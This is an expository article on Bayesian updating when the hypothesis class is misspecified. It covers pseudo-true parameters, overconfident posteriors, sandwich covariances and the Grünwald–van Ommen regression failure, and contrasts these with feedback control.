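# Bayesian inference under model misspecification and the robustness of feedback correction

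## Hypothesis classes, Bayesian updating and feedback: the background

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data. The learner gives a probability to each of several descriptions of the world and revises those probabilities as observations come in. Feedback control is a method of acting: a device measures how far some quantity is from where it should be and pushes it back. Both have to work in surroundings that nobody can describe completely. In 2009 Richard Kennaway set them against each other in a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many members treated Bayes' theorem as the foundation of all successful thought and action. Thermostats and cruise controls reach their goals with no model of the world and no probabilities, he pointed out, so is Bayesian reasoning needed to build a machine that acts well? (He left the machine's exact powers unnamed.)

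A thermostat has only one goal, but according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), any agent that can handle a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. For such agents, the practical questions are what happens where the model is wrong, and how far correcting measured errors, as a thermostat does, can compensate.

### Bayes' rule and the hypothesis class

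Suppose an inspector wants to know how often a machine turns out defective parts, and considers two hypotheses: one part in ten, or three in ten. Those two make up the inspector's hypothesis class, the set of candidate descriptions of the world that get any probability at all. The probabilities they get before the inspector has looked at a single part, say one half each, are the prior. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to what the inspector then observes. The posterior is the set of probabilities the inspector holds afterwards, and Bayes' rule says how to compute it:

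P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. P(e) is the sum of P(e | h) × P(h) over every hypothesis in the class, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The first part is defective. The probability of this is 0.1 under the one-in-ten hypothesis and 0.3 under the three-in-ten hypothesis. Multiplying each by its prior of 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.15, and dividing these by their sum, 0.20, gives posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75. The second part is fine, which is a little more likely under the one-in-ten hypothesis (0.9 against 0.7), so the same arithmetic moves the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.70. The posterior after each part becomes the prior for the next.

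A bad prior does little lasting harm here. A second inspector might start out 99 to 1 in favour of a defect rate of one in ten, when the true rate is three in ten. After 100 parts, 30 of them defective, the evidence favours three in ten by about 4.7 million to one. The first inspector ends up with those odds and the second with about 48,000 to one, so both are nearly certain of the true rate.

Suppose the machine actually makes two defective parts in ten, a possibility neither inspector has considered. After 1,000 parts, 200 of them defective, the evidence favours three in ten over one in ten by about 130 million to one. This is because three in ten has the smaller KL divergence from the truth, which is the average extra log loss per observation compared with predicting from the true rate. The stubborn inspector's odds have also passed a million to one by this point. Both inspectors are practically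 certain of something false, and another thousand parts will make them more certain.

This second situation is misspecification. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters describes exactly how the data arose, and misspecified otherwise. This definition applies whether the fault lies in the model or the data. A few wild outliers, for example, might be recording errors, or they might come from a real process that the model leaves out. Jewson also describes the contrast between the two inspectors in general terms. In models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally can't reduce the effect of a wrong model. Bayes' rule only moves probability around inside the class, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability never gains any.

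The inspectors could expand the class to every defect rate from zero to one, including two in ten. But all of these hypotheses would still assume that the rate stays constant and that, given the rate, defects occur independently. If the cutting tool wears down over a shift, defects become more common towards the end, and no constant rate describes that pattern.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a version of the definition for AI agents that accounts for their actions. Each hypothesis in the agent's class assigns a probability distribution over consequences to every action the agent could take. The class is misspecified if the true process lies outside its closure, which is roughly the set of processes that its members can approximate arbitrarily closely. This definition is somewhat narrower than Jewson's because a class that doesn't contain the true process, but can approximate it arbitrarily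 closely, isn't misspecified.

### Why the truth is usually missing

Models in applied statistics are usually misspecified. A full probability model involves infinitely many probability statements, and as Jewson says, nobody has time to elicit them all for a particular problem. Analysts therefore write down a workable model and hope that their conclusions don't depend on its simplifications.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent in the physical world is too small to model its environment exactly. The textbook agent stands outside its environment and is big enough to hold a model of every way the environment could be. A real agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the whole would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would need to be as large as the agent itself. The assumption they call realizability, that the prior gives the true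 environment at least some probability, therefore fails for any agent that has to represent its world in full detail.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent's hypothesis class could still contain the truth in some sense. The agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, which could fit in a short description, but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, so an agent that can't compute those probabilities can't apply the rule, even if one of its hypotheses is true.

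The problem is worse when the environment contains other minds. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where the construction crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map of the route can be correct, however many maps one starts with. Milder versions of this contrived case are common wherever people or other programs can anticipate what an agent will do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) lists predictors, humans, institutions and other AI agents among the things that put an environment outside an agent's model class, and warns that Bayesian methods can then produce confident but wrong posteriors.

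Reinforcement learning researchers, who study agents that learn by trial and reward, use the term "big world hypothesis" for the view that making a machine larger would mostly not remove misspecification. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton, who hold that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" and can neither perceive its full state nor represent the best action for every state. The paper contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models tend to converge on the same optimal representation, if there is one, as they grow. It remarks that much recent work implicitly favors the second view.

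Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized the first view in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, its environment, much as a pattern of cells can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple local rules decide which cells are on. They prove that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is in the position of one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states. More capacity reduces the agent's errors, but the agent is still part of the world it is trying to predict. They also prove that, in their setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This second result depends on the goal they chose, which rewards an agent for continually finding new behaviour that it can learn to predict, so it doesn't show that a fixed model does worse on every task. The result about capacity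 doesn't depend on that goal.

Demski and Garrabrant state precisely what Bayesian updating still guarantees when the truth is not in the hypothesis class. The learner gives the data at least as much probability as any hypothesis's prior probability times the probability that hypothesis gave the data. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss can exceed a hypothesis's by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. For the inspector who began at one half each, the excess over the better hypothesis's loss is therefore at most log 2, about 0.69, over any number of parts. For the stubborn inspector, the limit is log 100, about 4.6.

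The cap is relative to the best expert in the class, who may predict poorly. Measured against the true rate of two in ten, the inspectors' extra loss grows without limit. After 1,000 parts it is about 26 for the first inspector and about 30 for the stubborn one. Even the relative guarantee covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the posterior may swing back and forth forever, that its probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and that estimates of averages, hidden quantities or causal structure may be badly off.

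### The feedback loop

A feedback controller, such as a room thermostat, has a target, say 20 degrees, and a measurement, the temperature at its sensor. The difference between them is the error, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off based on the error alone. Outside influences on the temperature, such as sunshine through the window, an open door or a crowd of guests, are called disturbances. The thermostat contains no description of them and doesn't need one, because any effect they have on the room's temperature shows up in the measurement.

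Many controllers can vary how strongly they act. The simplest rule sets the strength of the action by multiplying the error by a fixed number, the gain. A heater with a gain of half a kilowatt per degree supplies one kilowatt when the room is two degrees too cold. A higher gain produces a stronger correction for the same error.

The alternative is to plan the action in advance from a model and carry it out without checking the result. Engineers call this open-loop control, and call acting on the measured error closed-loop control. In *Control Basics I*, a lecture from Sapienza University in Rome, Lanari works out the error under open-loop control for a weight on a spring. Once the weight has settled, its position equals the total force on it divided by the spring's stiffness. An engineer who wants it at a given position therefore multiplies that position by the estimated stiffness, subtracts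 the estimated disturbance, and applies the resulting force. The error is zero if both estimates are exact, and otherwise grows with the mistake in them.

In an invented example, the target is 10 centimetres. The engineer believes that the stiffness is 80 newtons per metre and that nothing else pushes on the weight, and so applies 8 newtons. The stiffness is actually 100 newtons per metre, and a steady 2 newtons push the other way. The weight settles at 6 centimetres and stays there because the plan doesn't respond to the error. A closed loop that applies 900 newtons per metre of error would settle the weight at 8.8 centimetres. It reduces the error from 4 centimetres to 1.2 without using an estimate of the stiffness or the disturbance.

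Catching a ball shows the same contrast. In the discussion under Kennaway's post, one method is for the fielder to estimate the ball's flight and run to where it should land, which works badly because nobody can estimate the flight well enough. The other is to run so that the direction from fielder to ball stays constant. The ball is then coming straight at the fielder, who never has to work out where it will land.

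A closed loop works only if its sensor measures the right thing and its action is strong enough to matter and pushes in the direction that reduces the error. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it switches the heating on when the room is too warm, makes every error worse.

A single algorithm can use both Bayesian updating and feedback. The Kalman filter is Bayesian updating for a quantity that changes over time. TU Delft's *The Kalman Filter* lists its assumptions as a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior and linear models with Gaussian noise, both for how the quantity moves and for how the measurements depend on it. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement, then corrects its estimate by an amount proportional to the prediction error. TU Berlin's *The Kalman Filter Equations* explains that the constant of proportionality, called the gain, is larger when the estimate is more uncertain.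 One of Kennaway's commenters offered the Kalman filter as evidence that control theory uses Bayesian inference extensively.

### What "safer" means

Both methods work from an incomplete picture, so both will sometimes fail. The safer method is the one with the better failure profile, meaning how visible its failures are, how fast they develop, how much damage they do and whether anyone can undo it. Speed matters because it determines how long people have to step in after noticing a problem. Reliability engineers use similar criteria. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want the failures of deployed AI to stay detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the failures of AI agents by the scope of the possible harm, its reversibility, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure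 before it did harm. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

Visibility is perhaps the easiest of these to overrate. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures into immediate ones, which set off an alert within minutes, delayed ones, which people discover within hours or days, and silent ones, which surface weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of the 36 public incidents Bajaj verified, 53% were silent. That figure isn't a failure rate, because the incidents come from sources like court documents and regulatory filings, which are unlikely to include a fault that someone caught in the first five minutes, and because one of Bajaj's six classes of failure is silent by definition. More generally, Pan and colleagues complain that incident reports seldom record how much a system was used, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.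 Still, the cases show that a serious fault can continue for a long time while a system's readings look normal. The worst case is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which Bajaj counts as AI, though that is a stretch. From 1999 its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches, because auditors took its output as the truth.

Bajaj separates blindness that a further monitor would cure from blindness that no available signal could cure, and the examples above include one of each. The two inspectors hold odds of over a million to one in favour of a false hypothesis, and the odds alone don't show that it is false. But the hypothesis predicted about 300 defective parts in 1,000 and only 200 turned up, a gap far too large to be chance. Comparing the prediction with the count would expose the problem, but Bayes' rule does not itself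 make that comparison. In the thermostat example, a lamp too close to the sensor warms it by five degrees, so the reading settles at 20 and the error is zero while the room is at 15. No calculation on that one reading can reveal the fault. Finding it takes a second thermometer or a person who notices the cold.

A failure can also rate well on one of the four parts of its profile and badly on another. An unstable control loop in an aircraft is obvious at once but may leave only seconds to respond. A slowly drifting estimate leaves months for a correction, but nobody knows that one is needed. Pan and colleagues insist that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person.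 By that standard, a learner that can report that none of its hypotheses fits is safer than one that can't, even if their predictions are equally bad.

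## What updating converges to when every hypothesis is false

Both inspectors became nearly certain that three parts in ten were defective, when the true rate was two in ten, because the three-in-ten hypothesis had the smaller KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence also largely determines what updating converges to in much larger hypothesis classes.

### The KL divergence and the pseudo-true parameter

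Suppose that an outcome x has true probability p(x) and that a hypothesis gives it probability q(x). The hypothesis's log loss on that outcome is −ln q(x), which is small if q(x) was high and large if the hypothesis had nearly ruled the outcome out. No forecaster can have a lower average log loss than one who uses p itself. The KL divergence is the average extra loss from using q instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

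The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if q agrees with p, and it is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. For the inspectors' machine, the divergence is 0.044 nats per part for the one-in-ten hypothesis and 0.026 for the three-in-ten hypothesis.

Repetition turns that small difference into near-certainty. The posterior odds between two hypotheses h and k are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each observation, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

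ln (posterior odds) = ln (prior odds) + Σ ln [h(xᵢ) / k(xᵢ)]

If the observations are independent draws from p, then by the law of large numbers the average of the terms in that sum approaches KL(p‖k) − KL(p‖h). After n observations the log-odds are therefore roughly n times this difference, while the prior's contribution stays fixed. The odds in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence grow exponentially. In a finite class with a single closest member, that member ends up with practically all the probability, even if it is false. Its parameter value is called the pseudo-true parameter and is usually written θ*.

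Suppose a learner observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.9. Their divergences from the true distribution are 0.223 and 0.511 nats per toss, respectively. After 100 tosses, the evidence favours 0.2 by an average of 28.8 nats, or odds of about 3 trillion to one. The standard deviation is about 18 nats, and about 4% of runs contain enough heads to favour 0.9. After 1,000 tosses, the chance of that is below one in a million, and the learner is typically almost certain that the fair coin's probability of heads is 0.2.

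"Closest" here means closest in KL divergence, which can favour a hypothesis whose rate is further from the true one. Suppose one part in ten is defective and the only hypotheses are one in a thousand and three in ten. The first is off by about 0.1 and the second by 0.2, yet after 100 parts, ten of them defective, the evidence favours three in ten by more than 70 billion to one. Each defective part is 300 times as probable under three in ten, and the 90 good parts favour one in a thousand too weakly to offset that. Jewson traces a more general fragility to the same cause, which is that log loss goes to infinity as a predicted probability goes to zero. Removing one outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, can therefore move the pseudo-true parameter a long way.

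Most classes contain a continuum of hypotheses, which makes the argument more delicate. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but may contain several values when it is wrong, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them. His *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point, and shows that it does so under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes the normal and the binomial.

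Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, such as those that leave the shape of a curve open. They found it unsurprising that the posterior concentrates where the KL divergence is smallest, since the likelihood is highest there, but the rate of convergence was harder to establish. Their theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near the closest member, and it limits the complexity of the class because convergence is slower in more complex classes. When the model is correct, it is usually enough for convergence that the prior gives some probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed by example that the corresponding condition is not enough when the model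 is wrong.

### Two equally bad hypotheses

If the learner with the fair coin instead considers 0.25 and 0.75, both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.144 nats, so the evidence favours neither on average. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log-odds are therefore ln 3 times the excess of heads over tails, which is a random walk in steps of ln 3.

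The learner usually comes to favor one hypothesis strongly. After 100 tosses, the gap between heads and tails has a standard deviation of ten, and a gap of ten gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to one. The gap is at least that big in 37% of runs. It is at least six in 62% of runs, which gives odds of at least 729 to one, and the learner ends up undecided in only 8%. After 10,000 tosses, a gap of 100 is typical and gives odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one. The odds never settle, because the gap is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often. The learner becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, over and over. The returns to zero become rarer as the tosses add up, so at most times the odds strongly favor one hypothesis.

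The learner becomes confident even though the coin is fair, because the posterior depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the data relative to the other. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the learner has 20 fewer than 0.75 predicts and 30 more than 0.25 predicts, or about 4.6 and 6.9 standard deviations. Both results would be extraordinary, but the second is far less likely, so the posterior strongly favours 0.75. The calculation doesn't take into account that a fair coin often produces 55 heads.

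If the learner's hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis, the chance that the data will ever favour a particular rival by 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. This limit no longer holds under misspecification. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows this with a fair coin and two hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of either hypothesis lies between 1% and 99% in about 27% of datasets. After a million tosses, it does so in fewer than 1%. More data therefore makes a confident posterior more likely, even though the two hypotheses are equally wrong.

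An exact tie is contrived, but a near tie behaves much the same for a long time. Yang and Zhu moved one hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.42, making it the better of the two, so it must eventually win. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets. The chance of this stays above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. They write that "the method may become overconfident before it becomes reliable." The effect depends on the hypotheses erring in opposite directions, since the better one dominated when Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42.

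They suspect that this explains the suspiciously high probabilities that evolutionary biologists get when they use DNA and protein sequences to infer which species are most closely related. The first Bayesian calculation of this sort, on five species of great apes, gave one family tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the genome. Probabilities near 100% have since become routine, even where changing the evolutionary model or the species sampled leads to a different tree with equally strong support. In simulations where the data contained no information about which of three trees was right, the posterior still sometimes strongly supported one of them.

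Economists have had the same trouble with the Smets–Wouters model, a widely used model of the macroeconomy. Smets and Wouters compared nine versions, and one of them received a posterior probability of 0.99. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on 1,000 artificial datasets, each built from randomly chosen blocks of the original time series. In 35% of these datasets, some version received a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so across the datasets. Oelrich and colleagues also note that Smets and Wouters went on using the base version, which had a probability of 0.01.

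Oelrich and colleagues then worked out, for linear regression, what makes the log-odds vary from one sample to the next. The variance grows when the models' best approximations to the truth lie far apart, when the models are flexible in ways they don't share, and when they underestimate the noise in the data. It doesn't depend directly on how wrong the models are, though very wrong models have more room to differ. Overconfidence is therefore most likely when researchers compare a handful of sharply different theories, which is common practice. A continuous family, in which every model has close neighbours, is safer.

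### A posterior of the wrong width

With a continuous parameter, a misspecified posterior can be centred on a sensible value and still be much too narrow. The standard result for correct models is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which applies to smooth models with finitely many parameters and a prior that puts some probability around the true value. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Its variance is H⁻¹/n, where H is the curvature of the average log loss at its lowest point, a measure of how quickly predictions get worse as the parameter moves away from its best value.

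The maximum likelihood estimate also varies from one sample to the next. In a correct model its variance is H⁻¹/n, the same as the posterior variance, so a 95% posterior interval covers the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that the posterior of a wrong model also becomes normal, under comparable conditions. It is again centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, which now approaches θ*, and its variance is still H⁻¹/n. But the estimate's real variance is

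H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n

where V is the variance of the score, the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation at θ*. Statisticians call H⁻¹VH⁻¹ the sandwich covariance, because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹. (With several parameters, H and V are matrices.) As *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) explains, V equals H when the model is correct, and the sandwich then reduces to H⁻¹. When the model is wrong, the two generally differ, and the posterior's spread can be a poor guide to how far off the estimate is.

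Suppose a learner estimates an average from n noisy measurements, assuming that the noise has a variance of 1 when it is really 9. The curvature H is 1 because it depends only on the assumed noise. V depends on the actual noise and is 9. The learner's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to either side of the estimate, but the estimate's real standard deviation is 3/√n. The interval therefore extends only about two thirds of a standard deviation each way and contains the true average about 49% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. If the true variance were one ninth instead, the interval would be three times too wide and would almost always contain the true average.

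Estimating the variance from the data could fix this learner's mistake, but it doesn't fix every mistake. Suppose the learner has the right noise variance, but a clerical error has duplicated every measurement. The learner treats n records as n independent measurements when there are only n/2, so its 95% interval covers the truth about 83% of the time.

These theorems assume a certain smoothness, but *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions for correct and incorrect models without the technical smoothness conditions. These versions instead require the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior to be concave in the parameter, which roughly means that each has a single hump.

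Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, showed that correcting the posterior's width generally lowers the risk of decisions about the pseudo-true parameter in large samples, where risk is the average loss over repeated samples. He replaced the original posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance. Another way to change the spread is to raise the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate.

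The size of the gain depends on the decision. Suppose the learner with the noise variance of 1 has to order a quantity equal to the unknown average, and each unit short costs 19 times as much as each unit too many. The cheapest policy is to order enough that the chance of a shortage is 5%. A learner who uses the original posterior adds too small a margin, runs short 29% of the time, and pays about twice as much on average as one who uses the sandwich covariance. If the loss were the squared error instead, both would order the estimated average, and the correction would change nothing.

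An interval of the right width is still an interval for θ*, which may not be the quantity of interest. Müller warned about this, and *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) quotes his warning and argues at length that statistical guarantees for pseudo-true values leave open how those values relate to the economic quantities the researcher set out to measure. θ* can still be useful. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that in regression, a learner who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still converge on the correct curve. The learner with the wrong noise variance also finds the right average. But the learner who believes that a fair coin lands heads one time in five has found θ* too, and it is a useless estimate of how often the coin lands heads.

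### The log-loss guarantee

A Bayesian has a good reply to all this: the learner's job is to predict, and the cap on extra log loss that held for the two inspectors holds here too. With π(h) as the prior probability of h, the proof takes one line, because a sum of probabilities can't be smaller than any single term:

P(data) = Σ π(k) P(data | k) ≥ π(h) P(data | h), so −ln P(data) ≤ −ln P(data | h) + ln (1/π(h))

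The derivation doesn't use a law of large numbers or require independent observations. It holds for every possible sequence, even one an opponent chooses to make the learner predict badly. This makes the second coin look less alarming, because however much the learner swings between 0.25 and 0.75, its total log loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis so far by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

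But the same coin shows how poorly a learner can predict when all its hypotheses are bad. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the learner has a total log loss of 78.9 nats. Predicting heads with probability 0.5 on every toss would have given a loss of 69.3. The learner made that prediction before the first toss, since equal weights on 0.25 and 0.75 average to 0.5, so it would have done better if it had never updated. The same thing happens with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.9, where the learner starts by predicting heads with probability 0.55 and ends up near 0.2. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the guarantee compares the learner only with single members of the class, and the good predictions came from a mixture of two.

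The guarantee doesn't carry over to other measures of success either. Grünwald and Langford studied classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. They constructed a learning problem in which the Bayesian classifier's error rate stays above the lowest achievable rate by a fixed margin, however much data it gets. Their class of hypotheses was countably infinite, so the failure doesn't require an uncountable one. The machine with one defective part in ten is a simpler example. The estimate of one in a thousand would be better for budgeting repairs, because it is off by half as much as the estimate the posterior favors, but the posterior all but eliminates it.

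The guarantee also doesn't cover the consequences of actions. Suppose a valve is certain to fail the first time anyone opens it under one hypothesis, which has a prior probability of 1%, and certain to hold under all the others. The learner gives failure a probability of 1% and opens the valve. If the valve fails, the learner's excess loss is ln 100, about 4.6 nats, which is exactly what the guarantee allows, however much damage the failure causes.

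The learner's choices also determine which predictions the data can test. If it never opens the valve, hypotheses that disagree only about what would happen if it did keep their relative odds. *Embedded Agency* uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that updates over all computer programs and chooses actions based on its updated expectations, to illustrate the difference between predicting and acting. AIXI's log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, even if its environment isn't in its hypothesis class. But the existing proofs that it acts well all assume that the environment is in the class.

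### When the truth is in the class and updating still fails

Bayesian updating can fail to find the truth even when the truth is among the hypotheses. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) note in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that if an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin toss or a die roll, Bayesian estimates converge to the true probabilities as long as the prior doesn't exclude them. With infinitely many outcomes, convergence can fail, and some Bayesians "will become more and more convinced of the wrong answer."

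In 1963, Freedman constructed an example in which the data are positive integers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, such as the number of tries up to the first success when one try in four succeeds. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. A neighbourhood here contains all the distributions that nearly match the truth on the first N integers, for some N. Such distributions can be badly wrong about larger integers and so have a large or infinite KL divergence from the truth. If the prior had given positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, the posterior would have converged to the truth.

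Such cases can occur despite a 1948 theorem by Doob, which implies that a Bayesian's prior assigns probability zero to the cases where the posterior fails to converge to the truth. That probability reflects only the learner's own beliefs, so the world can still be one of these exceptions. Diaconis and Freedman add that most combinations of a prior and a true distribution over the integers are exceptions, in a topological sense of "most".

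Bayesians replied, roughly, that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one case, the task is to estimate a fixed quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but otherwise of unknown shape. The prior over the possible shapes is of a standard type, called a Dirichlet prior. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate ends up near one wrong value about half the time, and near another, equally far on the other side of the truth, the rest of the time. The mean or median of the measurements would have found the right answer. The failure is narrow, because the same method works when the errors have a single sharp peak. There is also a general remedy for data on the integers, because one can approximate any prior as closely as one likes with a prior that converges to the truth, whatever the truth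 is.

These failures still matter to people who build flexible models to try to avoid misspecification. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, observe that in infinite-dimensional models even natural choices of prior may prevent convergence. Bayes' rule is equivalent to minimizing the expected log loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, a KL divergence that can be infinite. They replace the KL divergence with a bounded penalty and prove that, under some further conditions, the resulting posterior converges whatever the prior. If the class doesn't contain the truth, the posterior still converges only to the member with the lowest loss.

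## When more data leads Bayesian updating to worse models

Most theorems about misspecified posteriors describe how they behave eventually, and only under certain conditions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) showed how badly they can go wrong before then, even in regression, one of the most common tasks in statistics. The paper applied standard Bayesian methods to simulated data. The hypothesis class contained the right curve, the prior gave it substantial probability, and the data had no outliers. Yet as data came in, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted badly.

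### The regression experiment

A linear regression predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of input features plus noise. The standard version assumes the noise follows a bell curve with the same variance for every input. Grünwald and van Ommen used a nested sequence of such models, M0 to M50, where Mp uses the first p features. They put common priors on the weights and noise variance.

In the simplest experiment, the features are polynomials of a single number x, so M0 contains only flat lines and M50 contains curves of degree up to 50. The simulation tosses a fair coin for each observation. On heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, which belongs to M0. The prior gives M0 about 56% of the probability and M50 less than 0.1%. The model's only false assumption is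 that the noise level is constant, when the tails observations have no noise.

With 100 observations, about half of them at the origin, the posterior's average curve swings well away from zero, even though the points at the origin lie exactly on the curve the learner should find. In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the most probable model after only 50 observations had a degree of about 50. The same method did very well when they gave it only the points away from the origin.

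The main experiment has 50 independent features, and y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. M4, the model that uses those four features, is therefore the smallest that contains the true regression function. In the control condition, the noise variance is 1/40 throughout. In the other condition, half the observations are zero in every feature and in y, and the rest have a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance, and therefore the lowest achievable expected squared error, is 1/40 in both conditions.

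Over 30 runs, Bayesian updating performed very well in the control. With the points at the origin, its squared error was about three times the lowest achievable until around the hundredth observation. It also favoured overly complex models and underestimated its own errors. After that it slowly recovered. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of features to 100, recovery took far more data, although the extra features made almost no difference in the control. They infer that with unlimited features it might never recover, though simulations can't prove this.

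### Why bad curves gain probability

For any single hypothesis in these models, squared error and log loss are closely linked. If a hypothesis has expected squared error E and assumes a noise variance of σ², its expected log loss is

E / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For a given σ², a smaller squared error means a smaller log loss, and the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence also has the smallest squared error. A posterior that concentrated on that hypothesis would do well on both measures.

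But a Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. A mixture can be closer to the truth than any of its members, as when the coin learner's hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.75 averaged to exactly 0.5. This can't happen if the class is convex, meaning that every mixture of its members is also a member. The regression class isn't convex, because mixing two bell curves with different centres can produce a distribution with two humps. (Averaging two polynomials does give another polynomial, but what matters is whether the class is convex in its probability distributions.)

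The posterior probability of a model such as M50 depends on how well its mixture predicts. Given the inputs, the probability that a model M assigns to all the data breaks up into a sum of log losses:

−ln P(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = Σ −ln P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M)

Each term is the loss of the model's mixture, updated on the earlier observations, on the next one. A model therefore gains probability if its mixture predicts well, even if every curve in the mixture predicts badly by itself.

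An invented example shows how that can happen here. The best single hypothesis has the true curve and a noise variance of 0.025. Suppose the learner's posterior instead contains many complicated curves, all with a noise variance of 0.00625, a quarter of the best hypothesis's variance.

1. At the origin, all the curves agree that y is zero. The mixture's variance there is 0.00625, and its log loss is lower than the best hypothesis's by ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats.
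2. Elsewhere the curves disagree. If they scatter around their average with a variance of 0.01875, the mixture's total variance is 0.025, the same as the best hypothesis's.
3. The average curve can now be wrong without the mixture falling behind. If it misses the true curve by a mean squared distance d, that costs d / (2 × 0.025), or 20d nats per observation away from the origin. The 0.69 nats saved at the origin pay for this up to d = 0.035.

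At that limit, the mixture has the same log loss as the best hypothesis, but its squared error is about 70% higher. An individual curve's log loss is about 2.9 nats per observation higher than the best hypothesis's, because its predictions are very confident everywhere and usually wrong away from the origin.

Grünwald and van Ommen found the same pattern in their simulation. After 50 observations, the mixture's variance was far below the best constant value at the origin and, on average, slightly below it elsewhere. The mixture's average curve was correct at the origin but wrong at most other points. A model with 50 weights can produce this pattern because its curves can still differ widely after 50 or 100 observations. The data soon narrow down M4's few weights, so its mixture comes to resemble a single curve with constant noise. The same eventually happens to M50, which is why the learner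 recovers.

### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture has a lower total log loss on the data than the best single hypothesis. The name comes from information theory, where log loss measures the length of a coded message, so a lower loss means better compression.

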